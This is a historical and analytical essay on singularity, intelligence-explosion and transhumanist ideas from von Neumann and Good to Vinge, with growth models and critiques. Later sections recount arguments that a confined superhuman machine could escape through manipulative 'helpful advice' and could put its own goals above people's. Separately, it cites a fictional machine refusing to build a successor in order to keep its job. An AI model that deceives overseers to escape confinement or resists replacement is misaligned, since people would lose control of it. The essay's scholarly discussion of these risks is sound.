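# Accelerating returns, superintelligence and human enhancement: the visions, their critics and their influence

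## Where the ideas came from and the growth curves behind them

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to follow or foresee. The prediction rests on an old observation, that inventions make further inventions easier, and a newer one, that designing machines is a mental task a clever enough machine could take over. From the 1960s, a few writers built on these observations, including the British statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They wrote about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains of interest. Several of them also took part in transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed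 the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. Both sets of ideas later reached founders of AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI.

### A remark at second hand

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through a sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did founding work on game theory and electronic computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

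That is weak evidence for what von Neumann said. Ulam puts the remark just before it in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own words, but not this one. He gives no date and doesn't say which of them brought up the word "singularity". Ulam (1957), sending a draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, apologised for writing "in haste" to meet a deadline. The phrase may also be a mathematicians' joke. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, and so approaches no single limit, not even infinity. If either man had this technical sense in mind, the phrase fits an unpredictable future better than one of infinitely fast change.

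Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the essay that made the term popular, quoted the sentence but cautioned that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not the superhuman minds that Vinge considered essential. Von Neumann's own writing of the period mostly supports this reading. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for Fortune magazine, von Neumann (1955) wrote that technological evolution was "still accelerating", but the crisis he saw came from the size of the earth. He argued that human reaction times and habits fix how long most processes take, so faster technology had mainly let people operate over larger areas in the same time, and by the 1950s they were running out of room. He assumed that human reaction times would keep setting the pace, which later writers expected to change because a machine doing the thinking would not be tied to them.

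Lectures that von Neumann gave in 1949 offer some evidence against Vinge's reading. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a post on the forum LessWrong by lukeprog (2012) with a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, quotes him on automata, meaning machines that can build other machines. He said that below a certain level of complexity, each automaton can produce only simpler ones. Above that level the process "can become explosive", with every automaton making others more complex and more capable than itself. So von Neumann had the idea of runaway improvement among machines several years before he died. But nothing in Ulam's sentence connects that idea with the singularity, and Vinge's reading remains the safer one.

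### Three claims under one word

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work, Yudkowsky complained that people kept combining different theses under the word "singularity". He sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change, where he put Kurzweil, holds that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, and that this is too little because advances in technology speed up further advances. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict roughly when a given technology will arrive.

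Yudkowsky's event horizon school is Vinge's. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and once something smarter does the work the future will differ in kind. The strong form goes further and holds that nobody can predict anything about it. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. (The analogy carries less than it seems to. A weak player can't name the machine's next move but can predict with some confidence that it will win.)

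"Intelligence explosion" is Good's term for the rapid rise in machine intelligence expected once machines design better machines. The core claim is only that this feedback loop exists. The strong claim is that it behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until machines reach superintelligence or physical limits stop the process.

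As the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay points out, the core claims support one another, but the strong ones contradict one another. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the event horizon, which rules out such forecasts. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because the trend should steepen once machines do the designing. Evidence for one strong claim is therefore often evidence against another, and a smooth chip trend does not by itself support an intelligence explosion.

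The labels fit individual writers only loosely. Vinge, for example, also expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, which is essentially an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity", but Vinge only introduced its modern sense. Ulam had used the word in print 35 years earlier. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, still uses the division.

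### What "explosive" means in an equation

Much of the argument over these claims comes down to how strongly progress feeds back on itself, and one equation covers the main cases:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as the level of technology or the intelligence of machines, and dx/dt is the speed at which it grows. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent p measures the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, k·x^(p−1), which is the familiar "per cent per year". As x grows, this rate falls if p−1 is negative, stays constant if it is zero, and rises if it is positive.

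In these examples k = 0.1, x starts at 1 and time is in years. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as x rises. Better tools help, but the remaining problems get harder faster than the tools improve. With p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the next 11.7 and the one after that 16.6. With p = 1, the growth rate is constant, so x grows exponentially and doubles every 6.9 years.

If p is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. For p = 2, the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Because the intervals keep halving, their total always stays below 10 years, so x passes every finite value before year 10. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

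Double exponential growth falls between these cases, and writers often confuse it with the last one. In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. If the rate starts at 10 per cent a year and itself increases by 10 per cent a year, then x = e^(e^(0.1t) − 1). This is extremely fast, but x is finite at every date. The distinction matters for Kurzweil's equations, because a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of x also produces double exponential growth, whereas one proportional to x itself, as with p = 2, makes x reach infinity at a finite date.

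| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 (exponential) | Double exponential | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 50 | 12.3 | 148 | about 10^64 | no value |

Yudkowsky's strong claim describes a chain reaction of improvements. If each improvement triggers 1.1 more and every round takes the same time, growth is exponential. A finite-time singularity also requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough that their lengths add up to a finite total. Whether the rounds would shorten that quickly is an empirical question about how long it takes to test ideas, train systems and build hardware.

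Past data may not settle it either. With p = 1.1, the curve still reaches infinity, but only after 100 years. At year 10 it is at 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the plain exponential. Measurement error could easily hide that gap of about 5 per cent, so two forecasters can fit the same record about equally well and disagree about whether a singularity is coming.

### A singularity with a date on it

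Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) applied such an equation to data on the human population in *Doomsday*. They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois and began with the logistic curve, which biologists use for fruit flies in milk bottles. In this curve, crowding lowers the growth rate until numbers settle at a ceiling. Its early part looks exponential, which is one reason people confuse the two. They suggested that humans might behave differently because they communicate. A larger population can form more effective coalitions against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

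They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit put p at about 2.01, and the estimates typically deviated from the curve by around 7 per cent. The fitted population became infinite at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, which the paper's full title gives as Friday, 13 November 2026. The doubling time is always about half the time left before the singularity. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the figures available in his day.

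For a while the curve predicted population well. In 1987 the journal Science published a piece by Stuart Umpleby titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the growth rate had already peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the real population began to lag behind the curve in about 1993. The formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when the true figure was under 8 billion.

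Von Foerster and colleagues had made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and they used it to argue for birth control. Read that way, the paper holds up. The equation had to stop applying by the date at which it gave an infinite population, and people were having fewer children long before then. But the case should worry anyone who extrapolates, because the equation had fit two thousand years of data well and nothing in that fit showed that the exponent was about to change.

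A loop in which AI improves AI need not fail the way the population loop did, because it wouldn't depend on parents' decisions about children, though other links in it might be slow. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes AI-driven improvement in software, in chip technology and in chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and AI will probably automate it first. Chip production has the longest delays because it requires building factories. The paper considers several possibilities, including a runaway in software alone and one that requires all three.

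### Transhumanism before it had organisations

The wish to improve human beings has a separate history, much of it older than the computer. Bostrom (2005), who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, tells it in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. His account of the modern part starts in 1923, when the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus*, a bestselling essay predicting that people would use genetics to become taller, healthier and smarter and would grow babies in artificial wombs. Haldane expected disgust, and thought that every biological invention looks like a perversion at first. J. D. Bernal followed in 1929 with bionic implants and space colonies. Bertrand Russell had already replied to Haldane that without more kindliness in the world, technology would mostly help people harm one another. Eugenics soon justified that worry. American authorities forcibly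 sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and the Nazi programme ended in mass murder. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley proposed the name "transhumanism", apparently its first use, for the belief that humanity could transcend itself as a whole. By then the public had good reason to distrust grand plans for human improvement.

Much of what came next happened outside universities and governments. Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* (1962) launched cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, taught in New York in the 1960s and gathered a group of optimists called the UpWingers. By 1989 he was listing signs that a person was already becoming "transhuman", including plastic surgery and constant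 travel, though even Bostrom finds no good explanation of why plastic surgery would bring anyone closer to being posthuman. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was more technically ambitious. It described machines that would assemble objects molecule by molecule, which gave cryonics a possible means of repairing frozen bodies. In the 1970s and 1980s there were clubs for life extension, space colonies, cryonics and futurism, but they were often out of touch with one another and, on Bostrom's account, shared no worldview.

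### How to tell whether an idea had influence

The doomsday paper drew press reports and appeared in the comic strip *Pogo*, according to IBTimes UK, but wrong ideas can also influence people, so this attention doesn't show that the paper's curve was right. A resemblance between two ideas also doesn't show that one influenced the other. The novelist Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines would become humanity's successors, and lukeprog rightly lists him as a forerunner, but Butler may have had no effect on later writers. There is better evidence that Ulam and Good influenced Vinge, because he quotes both of them.

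Quotations of that sort are documentary evidence. Along with letters, charters and archived mailing lists from the time, they are usually the best kind, because their writers didn't know how things would turn out. Donations are also evidence, since they show that somebody cared enough to give money, though the donor may have had several motives. An institution counts as evidence when its founding purpose names the idea, or when people bring the idea there from another organisation. The last kind is testimony, such as a founder or researcher saying years later that a certain book changed their life. Testimony is often the only evidence of what someone was thinking, but like Ulam's famous sentence, it is one person's memory, written down later, and the words can't be checked.

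## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine and its reception among early AI researchers

Good was a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, where he served as Alan Turing's chief statistician for much of the Second World War, according to James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. By the early 1950s Turing was saying that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and would probably take control at some stage. Good proposed that this could happen quickly if machines designed better machines. The idea had already appeared in a 1935 science fiction story by John Campbell, in which an alien race sets a thinking machine the task of making a better one, and it improves faster and faster.

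### The lecture at IBM

In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM's research laboratory on the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to sort shapes without detailed programming. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Good liked the line of research more than the results. He wrote that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems and, as far as he knew, hadn't properly reported his experiments. Good credited Rosenblatt first with choosing a good name and getting publicity and a $100,000 grant.

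On the last page, Good predicted that once there was a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could have it design a better one. At that point, he said, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

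Good also suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which might lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. This was an early argument about what later writers call takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The case for a sudden transition depends on the critical size, for which Good gave no evidence.

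### The 1965 paper

The better-known version grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good gives little argument for it. He says the machine would offer the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve problems made by "microbes and men" as well as the social problems it would itself create. He doesn't say which danger would otherwise wipe out humanity, or why the machine has to be built early. Barrat connects the sentence with the Cold War, which is plausible because Good drafted the text six months after the Cuban missile crisis.

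Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so by definition the machine is better at it than any human engineer. Good then says that the machine could design even better machines and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This is a bigger step than he makes it look, because a machine might beat every human engineer and still fail to improve much on its own design.

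Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often leave out the proviso. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quoted the passage but stopped just before it. The proviso is also an odd safeguard, because people would have to trust the machine's advice before they knew how to control it. In 1958 Good had wanted people to give the machines the right aim, but by 1965 he expected to get the method of control from the machine itself.

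Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, in building one. On those figures, the investment would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But Good also said it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, because it might make the human race redundant. If the machine could just as easily be worth minus a megakeynes, a tiny chance of building it no longer justifies the investment.

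Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only average intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He gave no support for that figure. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

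### How the machine was supposed to think

Most of the 1965 paper is about brains. Good estimated that the human cortex had about five billion neurons, a large share of them working at the same time, whereas the computers of the day worked through one step at a time. He thought computers would probably become about a million times faster than neurons, but that the first ultraintelligent machine would still have to be "ultraparallel". He assumed it would use a very large artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters in place of wires, so that tuning two neurons to the same frequency would connect them. An ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system would work alongside the network. People would teach the network much as they teach a child, by reward and punishment, and it would need to be very good at ordinary language.

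Good adapted a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb for the network's inner workings. In Hebb's theory, a cell assembly is a large group of neurons that are active together for up to half a second, and it corresponds roughly to one conscious thought. Good added subassemblies, which are smaller groups with denser internal connections. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. They help determine which assembly fires next, so the next thought depends on the last several thoughts, not just the latest one.

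His example is reciting the digits of pi. You can't tell what follows from the last digit, 6, alone, but you can from the last six, 415926, provided that this string occurs only once in the stretch you have memorised (the next digit is 5). The subassemblies left over from the earlier digits would carry that information. In this theory, learning consists of small random changes that strengthen connections the brain has just used and weaken those it hasn't.

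Good also used the theory to explain what meaning is for. Suppose people could word every proposition in 100 different ways. A machine that stored the wordings would need 100 × 100, or 10,000, links to connect one proposition with another, while a machine that stored meanings would need only one. Good concluded that understanding is a way for both brains and machines to economize.

Good called his proposal speculative and offered no blueprint. His general approach has held up well, since the leading AI systems of the 2020s are large artificial neural networks that handle language fluently and run on highly parallel chips. But the tiny radios he suggested were not adopted, and the designers of these systems did not work from his idea of subassemblies.

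Good's predicted dates were less accurate. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1988 counting from the lecture. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### From survival to extinction

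Late in life Good seems to have reversed his opening sentence. After Good died, Barrat visited Virginia Tech, where Good had taught from 1967. Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a short biography that Good had written in the third person for a computing award in 1998. Nobody read it out at the ceremony. In the biography, as Barrat quotes it, Good recalls the line about survival and says that he "now suspects" that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

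Good's written statement is better evidence than someone's memory of a conversation, but readers have it only through one journalist, Barrat, whose chronology isn't always right. He says the idea of an intelligence explosion emerged after an evaluation of the perceptron for IBM in 1960, but Good had already described it at IBM in 1958. Still, the quotation is in character. Extermination was one of two outcomes in the IBM lecture, so Good was mostly returning to an old worry. Hardly anyone had seen the biography before Barrat published it, so it can't have influenced the debate until then.

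### Chalmers's version of the argument

Good's argument takes up a single paragraph. Chalmers rebuilt it so that critics would have to say which part they rejected. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

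1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

All three hold only "absent defeaters", meaning things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a decision not to go ahead, and the machine in Good's science fiction story, which is worried about its job.

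Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. One of its problems is that intelligence might evolve extremely rarely in the universe. Human existence doesn't rule this out, because any beings who wonder about the question must live where intelligence did evolve.

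The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Better programs and learning algorithms fit this description. Having children doesn't, because it makes human brains easily but offers no obvious way to make more intelligent ones. This is a stronger answer to Bowden than Good's own. Copying a brain into a computer has the same limitation, though researchers could run the copy faster or experiment on it.

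Chalmers uses Good's reasoning to support his third premise. If the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount, δ, and every machine can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this thesis as the argument's most promising target for objections. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to only 5 per cent in the next and then 2.5.

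The outcome depends heavily on how the gains change from one generation to the next. With a steady gain of 10 per cent, the machines reach 100 times their starting level in 49 generations. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, they never get more than about 21 per cent above that level. If the gains instead shrink as 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent (10 divided by the number of the generation), there is no ceiling, but reaching 100 times the starting level takes about 60 billion billion generations. Chalmers's opponents therefore need only show that returns diminish fast enough, without proving that intelligence has a limit.

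It's also unclear what a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would mean. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, and he restricts it to scales that match our intuitions. He also shows that the argument doesn't require general intelligence, only an ability, perhaps programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities would then increase rapidly to the extent that they correlate with it. Such a correlation seems more likely for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

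### McDermott's objection

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 articles in response. *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, by the AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), challenged the third premise most directly. McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit, and added that no method can be extended forever. The second point rests partly on P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven conjecture that for some problems, answers are easy to check but there is no fast general way to find them.

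In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered that his definitions already rule out shrinking increases, because each increase has to be at least δ. He added that he had used extendible methods only for the step from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) similarly replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't require unlimited improvement, only enough for machines to vastly outperform people. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott agreed with them.

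Chalmers is right about the logic, but including "at least δ" in the definition of a step doesn't show that machines can keep taking such steps. If they can't, the proportionality thesis is false, and McDermott's first objection still applies as an objection to that thesis. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the thesis.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, cites findings that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers have not become 33 million times as intelligent. This is evidence of diminishing returns to hardware. It is weaker evidence about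 intelligence, partly because whether a gain looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess players usually measure strength in rating points, and every additional 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Ray Solomonoff spent the whole summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth meeting that gave AI its name, and there he wrote about how a machine might predict how a sequence continues. Chalmers credits him with the idea of a "speed explosion", in which faster computers do the research that makes computers faster still.

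The simplest version of the argument assumes that computers double in speed every four years while people do the research. Machines then take over the research, and each doubling makes them think twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. The first doubling takes 4 years, the next 2, then 1, then half a year. After 7 years the computers are 8 times as fast, and after 7.75 years they are 32 times as fast. The intervals add up to 8 years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings.

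Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, made a more careful calculation, because his machines cost money. He starts at the point where AI has reached human level and the cost of 10,000 such machines, about as many as there were computer scientists, has fallen far enough for people to start buying them. His two equations are:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the budget. If R is 1, a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community. The first equation says that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. According to the second, the rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community, and A is set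 so that the human community alone doubles x every four years. Putting the two together gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, its growth depends on its square, which is the p = 2 case of the growth equation and leads to infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff called this date the infinity point. It depends heavily on the budget:

| R | What a year's budget buys at starting prices | Solomonoff's infinity point | Exact solution |
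|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the whole human community's capacity | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | a tenth of it | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | a hundredth of it | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

His figures are about a tenth of a year too high, which doesn't affect the argument. But the eight-year series is a simplification that leaves out the budget, since it assumes that faster machines replace slower ones immediately and at no cost.

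Solomonoff used the middle row as his example. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 brains' worth cost $100 billion. With prices halving every four years, that would fall to about $100 million by 2025. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, the infinity point would come in about 2036. But the software might come later than the hardware. He thought a general theory of problem solving, the main bottleneck, could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

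He didn't believe the infinite result. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that the doubtful part was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far depended on radically new technologies. He claimed only that the community would probably grow by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. In his equation, the community takes 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size, then about one more year to reach 100 times. By then the price of computing is halving every 15 days. No chip factory could be rebuilt at that rate, so even his cautious estimate depends on a fall in prices nearly as impossible as the one behind the infinite result.

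In an afterthought, Solomonoff argued that returns might increase, the opposite of Chalmers's diminishing returns, though he had no measurements to support this. He reasoned that two scientists who communicate well get more done than two working apart, and that the parts of one big machine would communicate far better than people can, so a machine with *n* times the capacity should be more than *n* times as productive.

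### Moravec's retina and Minsky's genie

Solomonoff guessed at the price of a brain, but Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to work out how much computing a brain does. From years of work on robot vision, he knew what it took to program a computer to find edges and movement in a picture, which the retina does before it sends anything to the brain.

In Hans Moravec's 1998 estimate, the retina sends about a million signals around ten times a second, each indicating an edge or a movement in one small patch of the scene. A computer needs roughly 100 instructions for each signal, so matching the retina takes 1 million × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 trillion. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he had used a smaller multiple and estimated 10 trillion. Extending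 the trend in prices, he expected that much power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

Moravec's starting point is better than most, because engineers had programmed some of what a retina does. His scaling from the retina to the whole brain is less reliable. If it is done by number of neurons instead of by volume, the brain is only about 1,000 times the retina, and the estimate falls by a factor of 100. That moves the date by ten years if prices halve every 18 months, and by more than 26 years with Solomonoff's halving time of four years. The estimate covers only hardware, and Chalmers thought the history of AI suggested that software was the main obstacle.

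*Mind Children* also contains the argument missing from Good's opening sentence. Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but he thought we had very little choice about building them, because a deadly virus or an asteroid will come sooner or later and a bigger, more capable culture has a better chance of surviving it. This is a reason to build the machines eventually, but it is a reason to hurry only if the other dangers are close.

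Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, was more worried about what people would ask for. In his 1984 afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, he wrote that a master who lets a servant choose the means risks accidents, and that these can be worse the more freedom the servant has. He added that we don't know our own goals very well, and suggested that if a genie offered us three wishes, we might sensibly use the first to ask what we want most. He saw the greatest risk in programs built to make themselves ever more powerful, because a slight carelessness in design could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours. He did not say when such programs might arrive. Good had said in 1958 that machines should have the aim of serving human beings, and Minsky's point was that nobody knew how to state that aim.

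### What the laboratories worked on

None of this seems to have changed what the early laboratories did. Some did try to make programs that improved themselves. Solomonoff reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon couldn't get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, though successful at other tasks, failed to find good rules of thumb for itself. But researchers had an obvious reason to want programs that learn to solve problems better, whether or not they expected an intelligence explosion, and Solomonoff cites Lenat, Simon and Minsky without citing Good. Solomonoff's own work on prediction began in 1956, two years before the IBM lecture.

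By 1985 researchers were, if anything, moving away from general intelligence. Solomonoff complained that too few people worked on general theory and that the commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply many facts about one narrow field, had lured bright graduate students into industry. In 1970 Good had hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he wanted an association for the purpose, but none appeared in that decade or the next. Muehlhauser and Salamon's list of earlier discussions of the subject names only five authors before Vinge's 1993 essay: Turing, Good, von Neumann, Minsky and Solomonoff. Moravec belongs on the list too, but a complete one would still be short.

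A few researchers' expectations did change, but it is hard to trace this to Good. Chalmers, who calls the 1965 paper "largely unappreciated" in its time, began thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory. The idea felt like his own, but looking back he thinks he probably got it from others, and the only book he names is *Mind Children*.

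## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the technological singularity

In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short column for the January 1983 issue of Omni magazine, comparing the arrival of minds greater than ours to the impenetrable centre of a black hole. As a novelist, he complained that their arrival made realistic stories about the far future impossible. He argued that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between for readers to understand its world.

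Vinge made the full case ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium in Westlake, Ohio. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), list about 75 attendees, many of them from the agency's Lewis Research Center. The organisers had asked for speculative ideas about the distant future, and another contributor proposed an expedition to survey and eventually colonise the Milky Way. NASA's sponsorship therefore does not mean the agency agreed with Vinge.

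### Four routes, and why nobody could close them

Vinge named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they could reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

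Vinge took the number of routes to superintelligence as a further reason for confidence, but by his own account the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so they are not fully independent. If each route had a 30 per cent chance of success and all four were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 per cent. If the three hardware routes succeeded or failed together, it would be 51 per cent.

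Vinge expected rapid change afterwards mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because the only way to test a new design is to let it live or die. People can imagine the consequences of an action first, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that could run such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. These machines might also create still more intelligent successors, as Good had argued.

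Vinge then claimed that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

This is a good argument against one country banning the research alone. It is weaker against an agreement among all the leading countries, because Vinge doesn't consider whether they could check one another's compliance. It also depends on the race being worth winning. A government that expected the winner to lose control of the machine would have much less reason to compete.

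Competition also explains why Vinge doubted that people could make such machines safe. Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* had accepted that superhuman machines were coming, proposed confining them physically or by rules so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge answered that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than unrestricted rivals, so people would prefer to develop the dangerous ones.

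### The prisoner and the dog

Vinge argued that physical confinement would fail. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. One minute for the masters is almost two years for the prisoner. But this extra time to think doesn't give the prisoner more information. If a master takes ten seconds to type a reply, the prisoner waits nearly four months for it, and the plan still depends on somebody outside acting on the advice.

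Vinge called this kind of mind, human-like but faster, weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind, though he admitted it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. As a comparison, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. He evidently thought not, though he added that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result.

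The example makes it plausible that speed can't supply an ability a mind lacks altogether, but it doesn't show that human minds lack any such ability. Moravec, another of the invited speakers, gave a reason to doubt that they do in the symposium's panel discussion, which NASA printed. He said that people can already handle problems of almost any size if they have enough paper and sharp pencils, and that they are limited by time. A faster mind with more memory could therefore solve bigger problems, and for Moravec that made it smarter. Geoffrey Landis, the symposium's technical chairman, disagreed, saying that Einstein's discovery of relativity would still have been impressive if it had taken him fifty years.

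Vinge and Moravec were partly arguing about the word "smart", but Vinge's claims depend on whether there is a step above human intelligence like the one between dogs and people. If there is, people couldn't follow a superhuman's reasoning, whereas if Moravec is right, they could in principle, given enough time.

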